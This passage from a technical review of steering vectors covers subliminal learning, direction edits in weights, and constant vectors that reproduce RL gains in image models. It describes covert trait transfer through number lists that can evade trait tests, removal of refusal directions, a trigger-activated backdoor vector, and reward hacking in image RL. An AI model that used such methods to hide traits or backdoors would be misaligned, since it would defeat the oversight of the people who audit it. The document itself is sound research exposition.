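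Nadaf also looked for the relevant structure before fine-tuning, by giving the original model identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activations defined a four-dimensional subspace for each subject, and these subspaces overlapped strongly, including the one for code. Projecting the subspace out throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the projection did not remove only the general misalignment. Projecting the subspace out after training removed only 36% of the misalignment.

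Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result when they steered models away from their misalignment directions during full fine-tuning on medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. The difference between subtracting a constant vector and projecting a direction out may explain this. Training can cancel a constant −s by learning to add s, and that learned shift remains if the steering stops. A projection removes whatever the model writes along the direction at that point, so the model can't compensate by writing more along it there.

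## Steering vectors written into weights by training or editing

In the studies so far, researchers started with a fine-tuned model and looked for a direction that explained it. They can also start with a known steering vector, train or edit it into a model's weights, and check whether they can find it there.

Training can write a steering vector into a model's weights through subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs that never mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. In the standard example, a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. Filters remove everything except numbers, and an AI judge discards lists with numbers that might refer to cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists without the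 prompt, starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), and their students named the cat 67.7% of the time on average, up from 2.0% before training.

### Sending a vector through lists of numbers

Blank and colleagues tested whether the lists can carry a steering vector by replacing the teacher's prompt with one. They added each vector at a single layer, only at the prompt's tokens, and had the steered model generate 100,000 lists of numbers. They then trained rank-8 LoRA students on the lists. Five were contrastive vectors that reliably changed the teacher's ordinary writing, for example into pirate speech or concise answers. Two others, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, had little effect on it. The rest were random vectors and randomly chosen directions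 from a sparse autoencoder.

For every vector, including the random ones, the student's average activation shift at the steered layer reached a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the teacher's vector within 1,000 training steps. This is far above chance, so training clearly shifts the student's activations in the vector's direction. However, at a similarity of 0.5, that direction accounts for only a quarter of the average shift's squared length.

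The students' writing changed only if the vector had a clear effect when added directly. Students acquired a random vector just as reliably, but it produced no recognisable trait. So a fine-tune can install a direction that a test for a particular trait would miss.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, tried the same with trained steering vectors in four models, adding each vector to the teacher across a band of layers. The student's shift matched the vector best around those layers, and the location of the best match moved when they moved the band. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher instead, the student generally shifted in the opposite direction.

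They also froze the student and trained a single vector on the number lists. This recovered vector had a high cosine similarity with the original. One original vector promoted the sentence "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", but the LoRA student still gave that sentence a low probability. Adding the recovered vector strongly enough made Qwen write it in reply to neutral questions. This was a favourable test because both vectors had the same form, one direction across neighbouring layers.

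### Why gradient descent finds the vector

Let p_s be the probabilities the model gives to texts when s is added to its activations, and suppose the student trains a vector u at the same place, starting from zero. Its expected loss on the teacher's text is

−E[log p_u(y)] = H(p_s) + KL(p_s ‖ p_u)

The entropy H(p_s) doesn't depend on u, and the KL divergence is zero when u = s. Copying the vector is therefore an optimal way to imitate the teacher. For a small s, the first step of gradient descent points along

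F s, with F = E[g gᵀ]

where g is the gradient of log p_u(y) with respect to u at u = 0, averaged over text from the unsteered model. F measures how strongly each direction affects the text. Since s·Fs is the average of (g·s)², it can't be negative, and it is positive as long as s changes the probabilities of some numbers. What s means makes no difference, which is why a random vector can be learned too.

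The first step doesn't have to point along s, because directions that barely affect the numbers are learned slowly. Suppose s = (1, 1), and F has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first step points along (1, 0.01), and its similarity with s is only 0.71. After 100 steps with a step size of 0.5, u is about (1, 0.39) and the similarity is 0.92.

A LoRA student can reproduce the teacher's numbers without adding a constant. But its weight matrices still receive the rank-one push along the average gradient described earlier. When the lists come from a steered teacher, that average should have a component along s.

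Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, prove a related result for prompted teachers. On average, a teacher's text has a higher log-probability with the trait prompt than with neutral prompts, and the average difference equals a KL divergence. For single lists, this difference had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 with the student's movement towards the trait after one update. After 200 steps the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85, but these figures compare the averages of ten groups of lists. Averaging removes noise, so the increase doesn't by itself measure how the signal accumulates.

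### When the transfer fails

The argument requires the teacher and student to have the same or nearly the same weights, because g and F are specific to a model. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. Blank and colleagues also trained other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the 7B model's numbers, and the rate changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

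Transfer also depends on the optimiser. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the cat preference transferred with Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent, even when both reached a similar loss. They found that a few LoRA parameters had gradients so large that they obscured the signal along the vector. Morgulis and Hewitt did get transfer with plain gradient descent, using learning rates hundreds to thousands of times higher than Adam's. Their teachers were steered rather than prompted, which gives a stronger signal, so Adam may help in practice without being strictly necessary.

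Blank and colleagues found that full fine-tuning picked up steering vectors more weakly, with similarities above 0.3, and did not pick up prompted preferences. Morgulis and Hewitt transferred steered traits with full fine-tuning. They also cite later work in which prompted traits transferred at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and amount of data suited the rank.

### Does a prompt act like a vector?

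Blank and colleagues argue that ordinary subliminal learning works the same way because the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector. They computed the average shift that the prompt causes in the teacher's activations. When they steered an unprompted teacher with this shift, its lists passed on the trait, and removing the shift's direction from a prompted teacher's activations prevented nearly all of the transfer. They also computed the trained student's average shift from the original model. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's value removed more than half of the effect.

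These tests show that the direction matters, but it is only part of what the prompt does. Adding the vector to the original model closed 32% of the gap in predicting the prompted teacher's numbers. Blank and colleagues chose the layer, strength and token positions separately for each test, and in several tests they applied one vector at every layer.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that when the teacher was steered, the student's shift resembled the vector most at the layer where they had added it. There was no such peak when the teacher was prompted, although the preference transferred at least as well. They computed their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the system prompt, so the low similarity with prompted teachers is, alone, weak evidence against Blank and colleagues.

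Their other test is harder to dismiss. A steering vector trained on lists from a steered teacher transferred the preference better than a LoRA did, but one trained on lists from a prompted teacher failed to transfer it. They trained at only one layer per model, so vectors at several layers might still work. Morgulis and Hewitt also couldn't recover a vector from prompted data in preliminary attempts.

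A student's update can also depend heavily on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. In students trained under the default prompt, switching the adapters on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching them off only at that word removed most of it.

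A constant vector added at every token would be unlikely to behave like this. The behavior looks more like that of a rank-one adapter whose gain is high at a few familiar tokens. This explanation fits the finding that, at ranks below 64, the leading rank-one component of each adapter was enough for most of the effect. It also fits the similarities Blank and colleagues measured, because they used training prompts, where such a gain would be high.

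The prompt's vector also predicts the outcome only roughly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the traits a student gained with those the vector promoted when added directly. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. In 75% of their wider set of tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

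Some transferred abilities seem to need more than one vector. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's unrelated text. The student explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, and a steering vector optimised directly for the task explained 39%. On inputs outside the training distribution, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%. The transfer required training on the teacher's probabilities for each token. A student trained only on sampled words learned the answer format but not the function.

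### Editing a direction into a matrix

One can also write a direction into the weights without training. For example, let d be a contrastive vector for brevity, of length 1, computed from prompts with and without an instruction to answer briefly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights. That is true of a matrix, but an output bias can absorb a constant offset such as a multiple of d.

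What a matrix edit can do is strengthen whatever the matrix already writes along d:

W → W + λ d(dᵀW)

The product dᵀW is a single row, so this is a rank-one update with output vector d and input vector Wᵀd. For an inner activation z, it adds λ(d·Wz)d, which is λ times the output's existing component along d, so the edit can't introduce brevity where that component is zero. Setting λ = −1 removes the direction from the matrix's output. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses the more general form λukᵀ, which allows any input vector k.

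Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.5. If the matrix outputs (2, 1) for some token, the component along d is 2, and the edit changes the output to (2.6, 1.8), whose component is 3. An output of (4, −3) has no component along d, so it is unchanged. An output of (−1, −0.5) becomes (−1.3, −0.9), so the edit pushes this token further from brevity.

### Behaviour can return while the edit stays

Glass and colleagues made two such edits in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One strengthened brevity, and the other weakened or removed the direction for refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights, using ordinary SFT on a general instruction dataset or RL with a reward model trained on preferences between answers (RLHF).

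| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Refusals returned after SFT, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained one. On average, answers mostly stayed short, but the models differed widely. The three Llama models' answers stayed as short or became shorter, while SOLAR-10.7B's lengthened from 72.1 tokens to 128.2, slightly above the original 126.5. Glass and colleagues don't report answer lengths for unedited models after SFT, so the training data may account for some of the Llama models' brevity.

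To see whether training had undone the edit, they compared the edit E with the later change in the weights, U:

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / |E|²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. A value of 1 would mean that U cancels E completely. Across 20 runs the average was 0.09% and the maximum 0.79%. A separate measure, the share of the weights' original strength along d that returned, averaged 0.4% and never reached 2%.

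Training changed the weights along d almost three times as much as along random directions, but in a new pattern. In the runs that had removed a direction completely, the change had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with the original pattern. Glass and colleagues interpret this to mean that about 93% of the change points elsewhere. Measured by squared length, the share is 1 − 0.071², or 99.5%.

They infer that the behaviour returned through other pathways. The weights alone can't establish this, because a small weight change can have a large effect if it acts on a large component of the activations. Suppose the original row dᵀW is (10, 0) and a typical inner activation is z = (0.1, 5). The matrix then writes 10 × 0.1 = 1 along d. Editing sets the row to zero. If later training changes it to (0, 0.2), the matrix again writes 0.2 × 5 = 1. For this input, training has fully restored the component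 along d, yet the reversal is zero and the weights have regained only 2% of their strength along d.

Someone who inspected only the weights would find the edit almost intact and could wrongly conclude that the model still behaved as edited. The same numbers could come from a model that has rebuilt the old direction from different inputs or from one that no longer uses it. Glass and colleagues did not measure the activations along d after fine-tuning, or steer along d again to see whether it still controls the behaviour. Either test would help to tell these cases apart.

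## Constant vectors that reproduce reinforcement learning in image and video generators

Reinforcement learning (RL) with a suitable reward also makes image generators better at writing the words a prompt asks for, or at putting the right number of objects in the picture. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, reproduced at least 90% of RL's reward gain in six image models by adding the same vectors for every prompt. This is surprising because every prompt asks for different words and objects, so a fixed vector seems even less suited to this task than to mathematics.

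### From noise to an image

These generators are diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and turn it into an image step by step. If x₀ is a finished image in compressed form and ε is noise, the states in between lie on a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At each step, the network takes the noisy state and the prompt and predicts a velocity, which the sampler uses to move from noise (t = 1) towards an image (t = 0). *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which image tokens and text tokens form two streams with separate weights. The two streams exchange information in both directions through attention.

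Most of these models run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

v = v_empty + w(v_prompt − v_empty)

With w = 4.5, this equals 4.5 v_prompt − 3.5 v_empty.

RL treats the sampling steps as a series of decisions. *DanceGRPO* (2025) and the similar Flow-GRPO adapt GRPO, the method that trained TinyLoRA, to compare the scores of finished images.

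### What the vectors may depend on

The main test model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, or SD3.5-M. Its 24 blocks have 47 outputs, one per stream except in the last block, which has no text output. Meral and colleagues added a vector of width 1,536 to every token at each output. They used separate vectors for the two passes and for the first and second half of the sampling steps, which makes

47 × 2 × 2 = 188 vectors

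with 0.29 million parameters in total, compared with 18.8 million in the rank-32 LoRA that Flow-GRPO had trained. The vector at a given token depends on the block, the stream, the pass and the sampling stage. It never depends on the prompt's wording, the token's position or the starting noise.

The sampler switches between four sets of constant vectors. On PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences, a single set of 47 vectors gained 1.30 points, all four sets gained 1.47, and the RL-tuned model gained 1.61. The single set therefore recovers about 81% of the RL gain. Nearly all of the further improvement from using four sets comes from separating the vectors for the two passes, and splitting the steps into early and late adds little.

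Separating the passes helps because of how the formula combines them. If a vector changes both velocities by the same δ, the result changes by 4.5δ − 3.5δ = δ. If it changes only the velocity for the prompt, the result changes by 4.5δ. A single set of vectors can't control the two velocities separately.

An output bias on the MLP would not exactly replace these vectors. Blocks of this kind rescale what each stream adds to its running vectors, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes, and Esser and colleagues compute the scaling from the noise level and a summary of the prompt. The effect of a bias added before the rescaling would therefore vary with the prompt.

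### Matching velocities

To fit the vectors, Meral and colleagues first generated images with an RL-tuned model. They mixed each image with fresh noise, gave the result to both the tuned model and the steered base model, and minimised the squared difference between the predicted velocities:

loss = mean |v_steered − v_tuned|²

Both models' weights stayed frozen, and the loss contains no reward. However, the researchers used the reward on validation prompts to choose how long to train on SD3.5-M. Choosing by the loss instead would have lowered the validation gain by 0.011 on text rendering and 0.021 on GenEval, both within the statistical uncertainty.

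GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The OCR reward measures whether text in the image matches the text in the prompt. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are two more models of human preference.

| Model | Reward | Gain from RL | Gain from vectors | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 1.560 | 1.416 | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, no KL penalty in RL | PickScore | 1.693 | 1.612 | 95.2% |
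| SD3.5-M | OCR | 0.344 | 0.325 | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 0.271 | 0.260 | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 1.522 | 1.370 | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | HPSv2.1 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B, video | HPSv3 | 1.309 | 1.465 | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B, video, all weights tuned | Puzzle rules | 0.080 | 0.072 | 89.8% |

The vectors can yield a higher reward than the model they approximate, as they did on Wan2.1, because the fit is imperfect and the remaining differences can raise or lower the reward.

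The last row comes from *VBVR-Pro* (2026), in which Xu, Wang and colleagues trained video models to solve visual puzzles, such as mazes, by generating a video of the solution. They scored the videos with fixed rules. The model in that row gained most of its ability from supervised training, which raised its score on familiar kinds of puzzle from 0.066 to 0.641 before RL started. The vectors reproduce only the much smaller gain from RL, and the recovery figure is fairly uncertain, with an interval of 76% to 106%.

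How well a constant vector works depends on where it enters the network. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) had already fitted a single prompt token to an RL-tuned model's velocities, but Meral and colleagues report that such a token recovers only 7% to 32% of the gain on SD3.5-M. Vectors fitted to velocities also did much better than vectors computed by averaging activation changes.

### Prompts the base model usually fails

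A high average could hide failures on difficult prompts, so the researchers tested those prompts separately. For each of four starting noises, they selected the GenEval prompts that the base model had failed with the other three, 146 prompts in all. The base model succeeded on 14.9% of them with the remaining noise. RL raised the score on them by 0.641, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain.

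On text rendering, the base model wrote the requested words exactly in 21.4% of images, the RL-tuned model in 62.9% and the steered model in 60.2%. In 1,382 cases, the tuned model succeeded where the base model had failed from the same prompt and noise. The steered model succeeded in 75.3% of these cases, and the tuned model succeeded in 71.6% of them when it started from different noise. The vectors therefore reproduce the tuned model's successes about as reliably as the tuned model does from different noise.

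Fitting the vectors on 64 prompts gave the same gain on 256 test prompts as fitting them on 10,000, so the vectors can't have stored the phrases they help to write. The frozen network must already be able to write those phrases. Its attention and normalisation turn the same vector into different changes for different prompts.

### How much of the tuned model they copy

The vectors reproduce the reward better than they do the full change in the model's output. On new noisy states, they closed 88.4% of the mean squared gap in velocity between the base and PickScore-tuned models, but only 68.9% for the OCR-tuned model. By this measure, the steered model lacks nearly a third of what RL changed in the OCR model, but the missing part makes little difference to the reward.

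As a control, Meral and colleagues replaced part of each LoRA with random numbers and fitted constant vectors to the result. The fit reduced the loss by 44.0% and 32.6% for the two randomised adapters, compared with 86.5% and 68.8% for the originals. Constant vectors capture part of even a random update because activations have a nonzero mean, but they capture about twice as much of the updates learned through RL.

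### Training the vectors with the reward

Fitted vectors only reproduce an improvement that RL has already made. To test whether RL could make the same improvement by training only the vectors, the researchers ran Flow-GRPO on a frozen SD3.5-M with the vectors starting at zero. The trained vectors achieved 103.6% of the RL-tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% of its gain on OCR.

This gives stronger evidence than the fit did that constant vectors are expressive enough for these two rewards. Vectors of the same form can exceed the full gain, so the fitted vectors' shortfall must come from the fitting. The LoRAs are finished public checkpoints that might also have improved with more training or a different learning rate, so this result doesn't show that vectors train better than LoRAs.

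### Comparing constants with adapters

Meral and colleagues also fitted a LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors, using the same images and loss. On SD3.5-M, it had rank two and changed the attention output projections. The LoRA and the vectors both recovered 90.8% of the gain on PickScore. The LoRA recovered 97.0% on OCR and 93.4% on GenEval, compared with 94.4% and 95.9% for the vectors. Neither difference was statistically clear.

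At this size, letting the shift vary with the input brought no measurable benefit. However, this wasn't the only difference between the methods, since the parameter count implies that the LoRA was the same in both passes and at every step, while the vectors had four versions. A much larger LoRA, with rank 32, did better, gaining 1.57 PickScore points. This was close to the RL-tuned model's gain of 1.61, so some of RL's effect probably depends on the input.

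A different test kept only the strongest rank-one piece of each RL-trained LoRA. These truncated adapters retained 43.1% of the gain on PickScore and 62.8% on OCR. In language models, by contrast, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* had found that the strongest piece accounted for most of RL's reasoning gains.

It may seem odd that a constant can beat a rank-one adapter, whose gain can also vary. But a constant can combine contributions from every piece of an update. If the singular value decomposition of ΔW has strengths σᵢ, output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ, the average shift is

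ΔWμ = σ₁(v₁·μ)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·μ)u₂ + …

which is a single vector however many pieces there are. Truncation keeps only the first term, even if v₁ is nearly perpendicular to the mean. For example, let the strengths be 3 and 2, with v₁·μ = 0.1 and v₂·μ = 1. The average shift is 0.3u₁ + 2u₂. The strongest piece contributes only 0.3u₁, about 2% of the squared length, while one steering vector can hold the whole sum.

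The truncated adapters were also at a disadvantage because nobody retrained them after truncation. Their low scores therefore don't show that a rank-one adapter trained from the start would fail, and Thinking Machines Lab's rank-one adapters did well on mathematics.

The comparison is fairer for the video models, because the same-size LoRAs there had rank one and were fitted in the same way as the vectors. On the puzzles, the adapter recovered 82.1% and the vectors 89.8%, again with no clear difference. On Wan2.1, the adapter recovered only 69.7%, well below the vectors' 111.9%. The inputs to the attention projections may have lacked the nearly constant component that a rank-one adapter needs to imitate a steering vector. The vectors also act on the output of the whole block, after the MLP.

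These results don't show that the RL update itself is low-rank. RL had changed every weight in two of the eight models, and vectors recovered about as much of its effect in those two as in the other six.

### Swapping the text's keys and values

Two models can earn the same reward by different means, so Meral and colleagues tested whether the vectors and RL change images in the same way by intervening on attention in SD3.5-M. They ran the unsteered base model on the same noisy state, took its keys and values for the text tokens, and substituted them in the steered model wherever image tokens attended to text. The image tokens then attended to the text as if steering had not changed the text stream. They did the same with the RL-tuned models and repeated the test for other attention routes between tokens.

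The table gives the percentage of each model's gain that remained.

| What came from the base model | Vectors, OCR | RL, OCR | Vectors, PickScore | RL, PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What image tokens read from text | 20.5 | 26.4 | 10.5 | 24.5 |
| What text tokens read from other text | 93.6 | 89.6 | 43.8 | 40.9 |

Replacing what text tokens read from the image left at least 84.4% of the gain in all four cases.

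Both kinds of model depend on the same route, and the two rewards differ in the same way in both. Raising PickScore requires changes that spread among the text tokens first, while improving lettering mostly doesn't. The two kinds of model could have differed here, since vectors fitted only to the image stream recovered 91.4% of the OCR gain without adding anything to the text tokens.

In a second swap, the OCR-tuned model's image tokens attended to text keys and values from the base model steered with the OCR vectors, and 95.2% of the gain remained. So the loss in the first test didn't come simply from mixing two models' activations. When the base model was steered with the PickScore vectors instead, 44.0% remained, more than the 26.4% with no steering but far less than with the OCR vectors.

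These swaps show that the two models share a route and that its contents are largely interchangeable between them, which matching scores alone could not show. They don't show that the two models compute those contents in the same way. They also cover only SD3.5-M, and the result may not carry over to Wan2.1, which connects text to video through a different kind of attention.

The text stream's contribution can take very few parameters. Restricting the vectors to text tokens, the pass with the prompt and the early steps leaves only 23. Fitted alone, these vectors recovered 89.5% of the gain on OCR and 73.7% on PickScore.

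### Other training methods and flawed rewards

All eight tuned models came from policy-gradient methods. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) instead adds noise to finished images and trains with an ordinary diffusion loss, guided by the reward. *DiffusionART* (2026) builds on this approach. Meral and colleagues tested neither this approach nor methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected images. The vectors fell short of supervised fine-tuning that taught a model to draw new subjects, so their success with policy gradients may not carry over to other kinds of training.

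The researchers also depended on checkpoints that others had released. They evaluated six RL-tuned video models, but only two had clearly improved on the relevant reward, and the video results are based on those two.

Recovery measures reward, and image models can earn reward in undesirable ways. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that unrealistic images full of artefacts scored highly on a wide range of rewards. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), training on GenEval alone often produces simplified compositions with missing backgrounds, and a KL penalty mainly delays the problem.

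The vectors reproduce these side effects as well as the gains. The PickScore-tuned SD3.5-M kept 55.0% of the base model's colour variation and 51.7% of its variety between images for the same prompt, while the steered model kept 54.2% and 52.2%.

In a user study, 25 raters nevertheless preferred the steered images to the base model's images 60% to 65% of the time, and rated them about equal to the RL-tuned models' images. The study tested the PickScore and OCR vectors but not the GenEval ones, for which missing backgrounds would be the main concern.

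## What a single direction can and cannot express

Meral and colleagues added the same vectors to image generators for every prompt, yet the vectors helped the generators write different words for different prompts. In a language model, a constant shift affects some prompts more than others because of the final conversion to probabilities, and attention can reverse the shift's effect.

### The same shift at different levels of confidence

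Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and a steering vector raises the logit of "yes" by 2 relative to "no". If p is the original probability of "yes" and p′ the new one, then

p′/(1 − p′) = e² · p/(1 − p)

This multiplies the odds by about 7.4 on every prompt, as in the earlier example with Qwen's opening word, but changes the answer on only some of them.

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Change in points |
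| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| 30% | 76.0% | 46.0 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

A model that always picks the likelier answer would change its answer, from "no" to "yes", only on prompts where the probability of "yes" started between about 12% and 50%. In a longer text, one such switch can change everything that follows, because each word the model generates becomes part of its input.

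If we ignore the final normalisation, adding a constant vector just before the output matrix shifts the odds between any two tokens in the same direction on every prompt. The vector therefore can't raise "yes" relative to "no" on some prompts and lower it on others. It can do that only if it is added earlier in the model.

### How attention makes a constant depend on the prompt

Meral and colleagues prove an exact result for a single attention head that reads both image and text tokens. Take an image token with query q that gives a share m of its attention to the text. Let t be the weighted average of the text values and g that of the image values, so the head outputs mt + (1 − m)g. Now shift every text key by the same vector δₖ and every text value by the same vector δᵥ, and leave the query and the image tokens alone. With d as the width of the head, the new share m′ and the new output o′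 satisfy

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δₖ/√d)

o′ − o = (m′ − m)(t − g) + m′δᵥ

The key shift multiplies the odds of reading text, and the factor depends on the query.

For example, let m = 0.2, d = 64 and q·δₖ = 8. The exponent is 1, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68 and the text's share of attention rises from 0.20 to about 0.40. Suppose the image average g is (1, 1), and the text average t is (4, 0) for one prompt and (0, 4) for another. Without a value shift, the head's output changes by (0.61, −0.20) for the first prompt and by (−0.20, 0.61) for the second. These changes have a cosine similarity of −0.6, although the added vector is the same, because each output moves toward its own prompt's text average. If another image token's query gives q·δₖ = −8, its share falls to 0.08 and its output moves in the opposite direction.

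The value shift is simpler. It adds m′δᵥ, a vector whose direction is fixed and whose size depends on how much the token attends to the text, so it acts like a rank-one adapter with m′ as its gain.

In this idealised case, the key shift multiplies every text token's weight by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same and the shift can't change which word an image token attends to. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, normalisation makes the shift differ somewhat between text tokens, so those whose scores rise most gain weight relative to the others.

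When image tokens attend only to text, as in the cross-attention of the Wan2.1 video model, the key shift cancels in the softmax, as BERT's key biases do. Consistent with this, adding a constant to the key input alone recovered none of the reward gain on Wan2.1, although the prediction is inexact because the model also normalises its keys. The full set of vectors still recovered more than the whole gain. A constant can therefore have varied effects by changing how much each token attends to the text, but other parts of the network must be able to do something similar.

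In a language model, a vector added at every token shifts all the keys together, so it can redirect attention mainly by changing the queries. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors hardly relied on redirecting attention in this way, but some tasks seem to require it.

### A constant vector that responds to a trigger

A model can learn to respond to a trigger through an update that doesn't itself detect the trigger. In a backdoor task from *Tell Me About Yourself*, a model has to choose risky options when the prompt contains a trigger and safe options otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained one vector and added it at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The steered model chose correctly on almost all new prompts of the same kind.

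They suggest that the trigger's value vectors may already point towards risk in some attention heads. The steering vector then only has to make the last token's query match the trigger's key. If the trigger originally receives 2% of a head's attention and the vector raises its pre-softmax score by 4, its share becomes about 53%, and the head copies the trigger's value to the last token. Without a trigger, the new query has no matching key. The same vector could also push towards the safe option by default, as long as the trigger's contribution outweighs that push when the trigger is present.

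To test the role of the queries, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those of the base model, from a chosen layer up to the last. Replacing them in all layers stopped the trigger from working. This is good evidence that the vector has to change what the last token attends to. The experiment doesn't test the other half of the explanation, that the trigger's values point towards risk.

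The steering vector's constant form doesn't explain why the steered model failed to report its backdoor, because the LoRA-trained models also did worse than unmodified Gemma on questions about the backdoor. The failure may come from the training task or the model.

### When inputs need opposite shifts

Some combinations of changes are impossible for any constant. Take two groups of inputs, A and B, and suppose the next step reads a score w·h from the activation h. The score should rise by 1 on group A and fall by 1 on group B. Adding a constant vector s changes the score by

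w·(h + s) − w·h = w·s

which is the same number for every input. It can't be 1 and −1 at once, so no constant can serve both groups, however we find it.

A good average can hide this failure. If 90% of inputs belong to group A, the constant that minimizes squared error changes the score by 0.8. This is most of the change group A needs, but it moves the score of every input in group B 0.8 in the wrong direction.

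A rank-one adapter can solve the problem if its gain separates the groups. Suppose the adapter's input z is (2, 1) for group A and (−2, 1) for group B. With a = (0.5, 0), the gain a·z is 1 for A and −1 for B. Any output vector b with w·b = 1 then gives each group the change it needs.

But the gain is linear in z, which also limits what the adapter can do. Suppose a feature equals −1 or 1 for inputs in group A and 0 for inputs in group B. A linear function's value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1, so if the gain is positive for all of A, it is also positive for B. A higher rank doesn't help here, because the change in the score is still linear in z. A higher rank does help if the groups need different directions, for instance if A needs a change in one score and B in another. A rank-one adapter changes the two scores in a fixed ratio, so this takes at least two directions.

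All of this assumes that the next step is linear in the activation. If the next step instead squares a feature that is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, adding 0.5 to the feature raises the result from 1 to 2.25 in A and lowers it from 1 to 0.25 in B. The backdoor vector probably also depends on a nonlinear step, the softmax in attention. The impossibility proof is therefore most relevant to vectors added near the output, and much less relevant to those added many layers before it.

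*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* (NeurIPS 2024) tested the limits of adding a fixed vector to the activations, using a small classifier that assigns several labels to each input. It gives an example in which a fixed vector is not enough. Shifts that depended linearly on the activations did better when the task needed more complex changes, but on easy tasks they needed more data than fixed vectors did.

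*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) used a similar toy problem and made it harder by packing features more densely, steering more attributes at once or giving an attribute more possible values. Fixed vectors did worse as the task became harder, while more expressive methods did so only when data was scarce. With little data, fixed vectors usually outperformed the more expressive methods at every level of difficulty, so a fixed vector can be the better choice even when it can't express the ideal change.

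Both studies used only toy models. In several of the experiments above on much larger models, adding a direction at a constant strength worked about as well as varying its strength.

### Different ways of finding a constant

Most studies of failed steering use contrastive vectors, which are computed by averaging. A failure could therefore mean that no constant vector works, or only that averaging didn't find a good one. Meral and colleagues' image experiments separate these possibilities by using vectors found in three ways, all put in the same places in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table gives the share of the RL gain that each set of vectors recovered.

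| Reward | Average activation change | Fitted to the tuned model's output | Trained with the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% | 103.6% |
| OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% | 104.6% |

The averages do little for lettering, but other vectors of exactly the same form do better. Someone who tried only the averages would therefore have underestimated what constants can do for lettering.

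Tests of a restricted set of layers need the same care. When Meral and colleagues kept only the vectors in one third of the blocks, at most 59% of the full set's OCR gain and 53% of its PickScore gain remained. But they took these vectors from the full set without refitting them. In a similar test, the image-stream vectors raised PickScore by only 0.02 points when taken from the full set, but by 1.33 points when fitted alone. Vectors trained for only a few blocks might therefore also do much better than vectors taken from a larger set. In language models, Sinii and colleagues' best single-layer vector did about as well as vectors at every layer with greedy decoding.

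### Subjects the model has never seen

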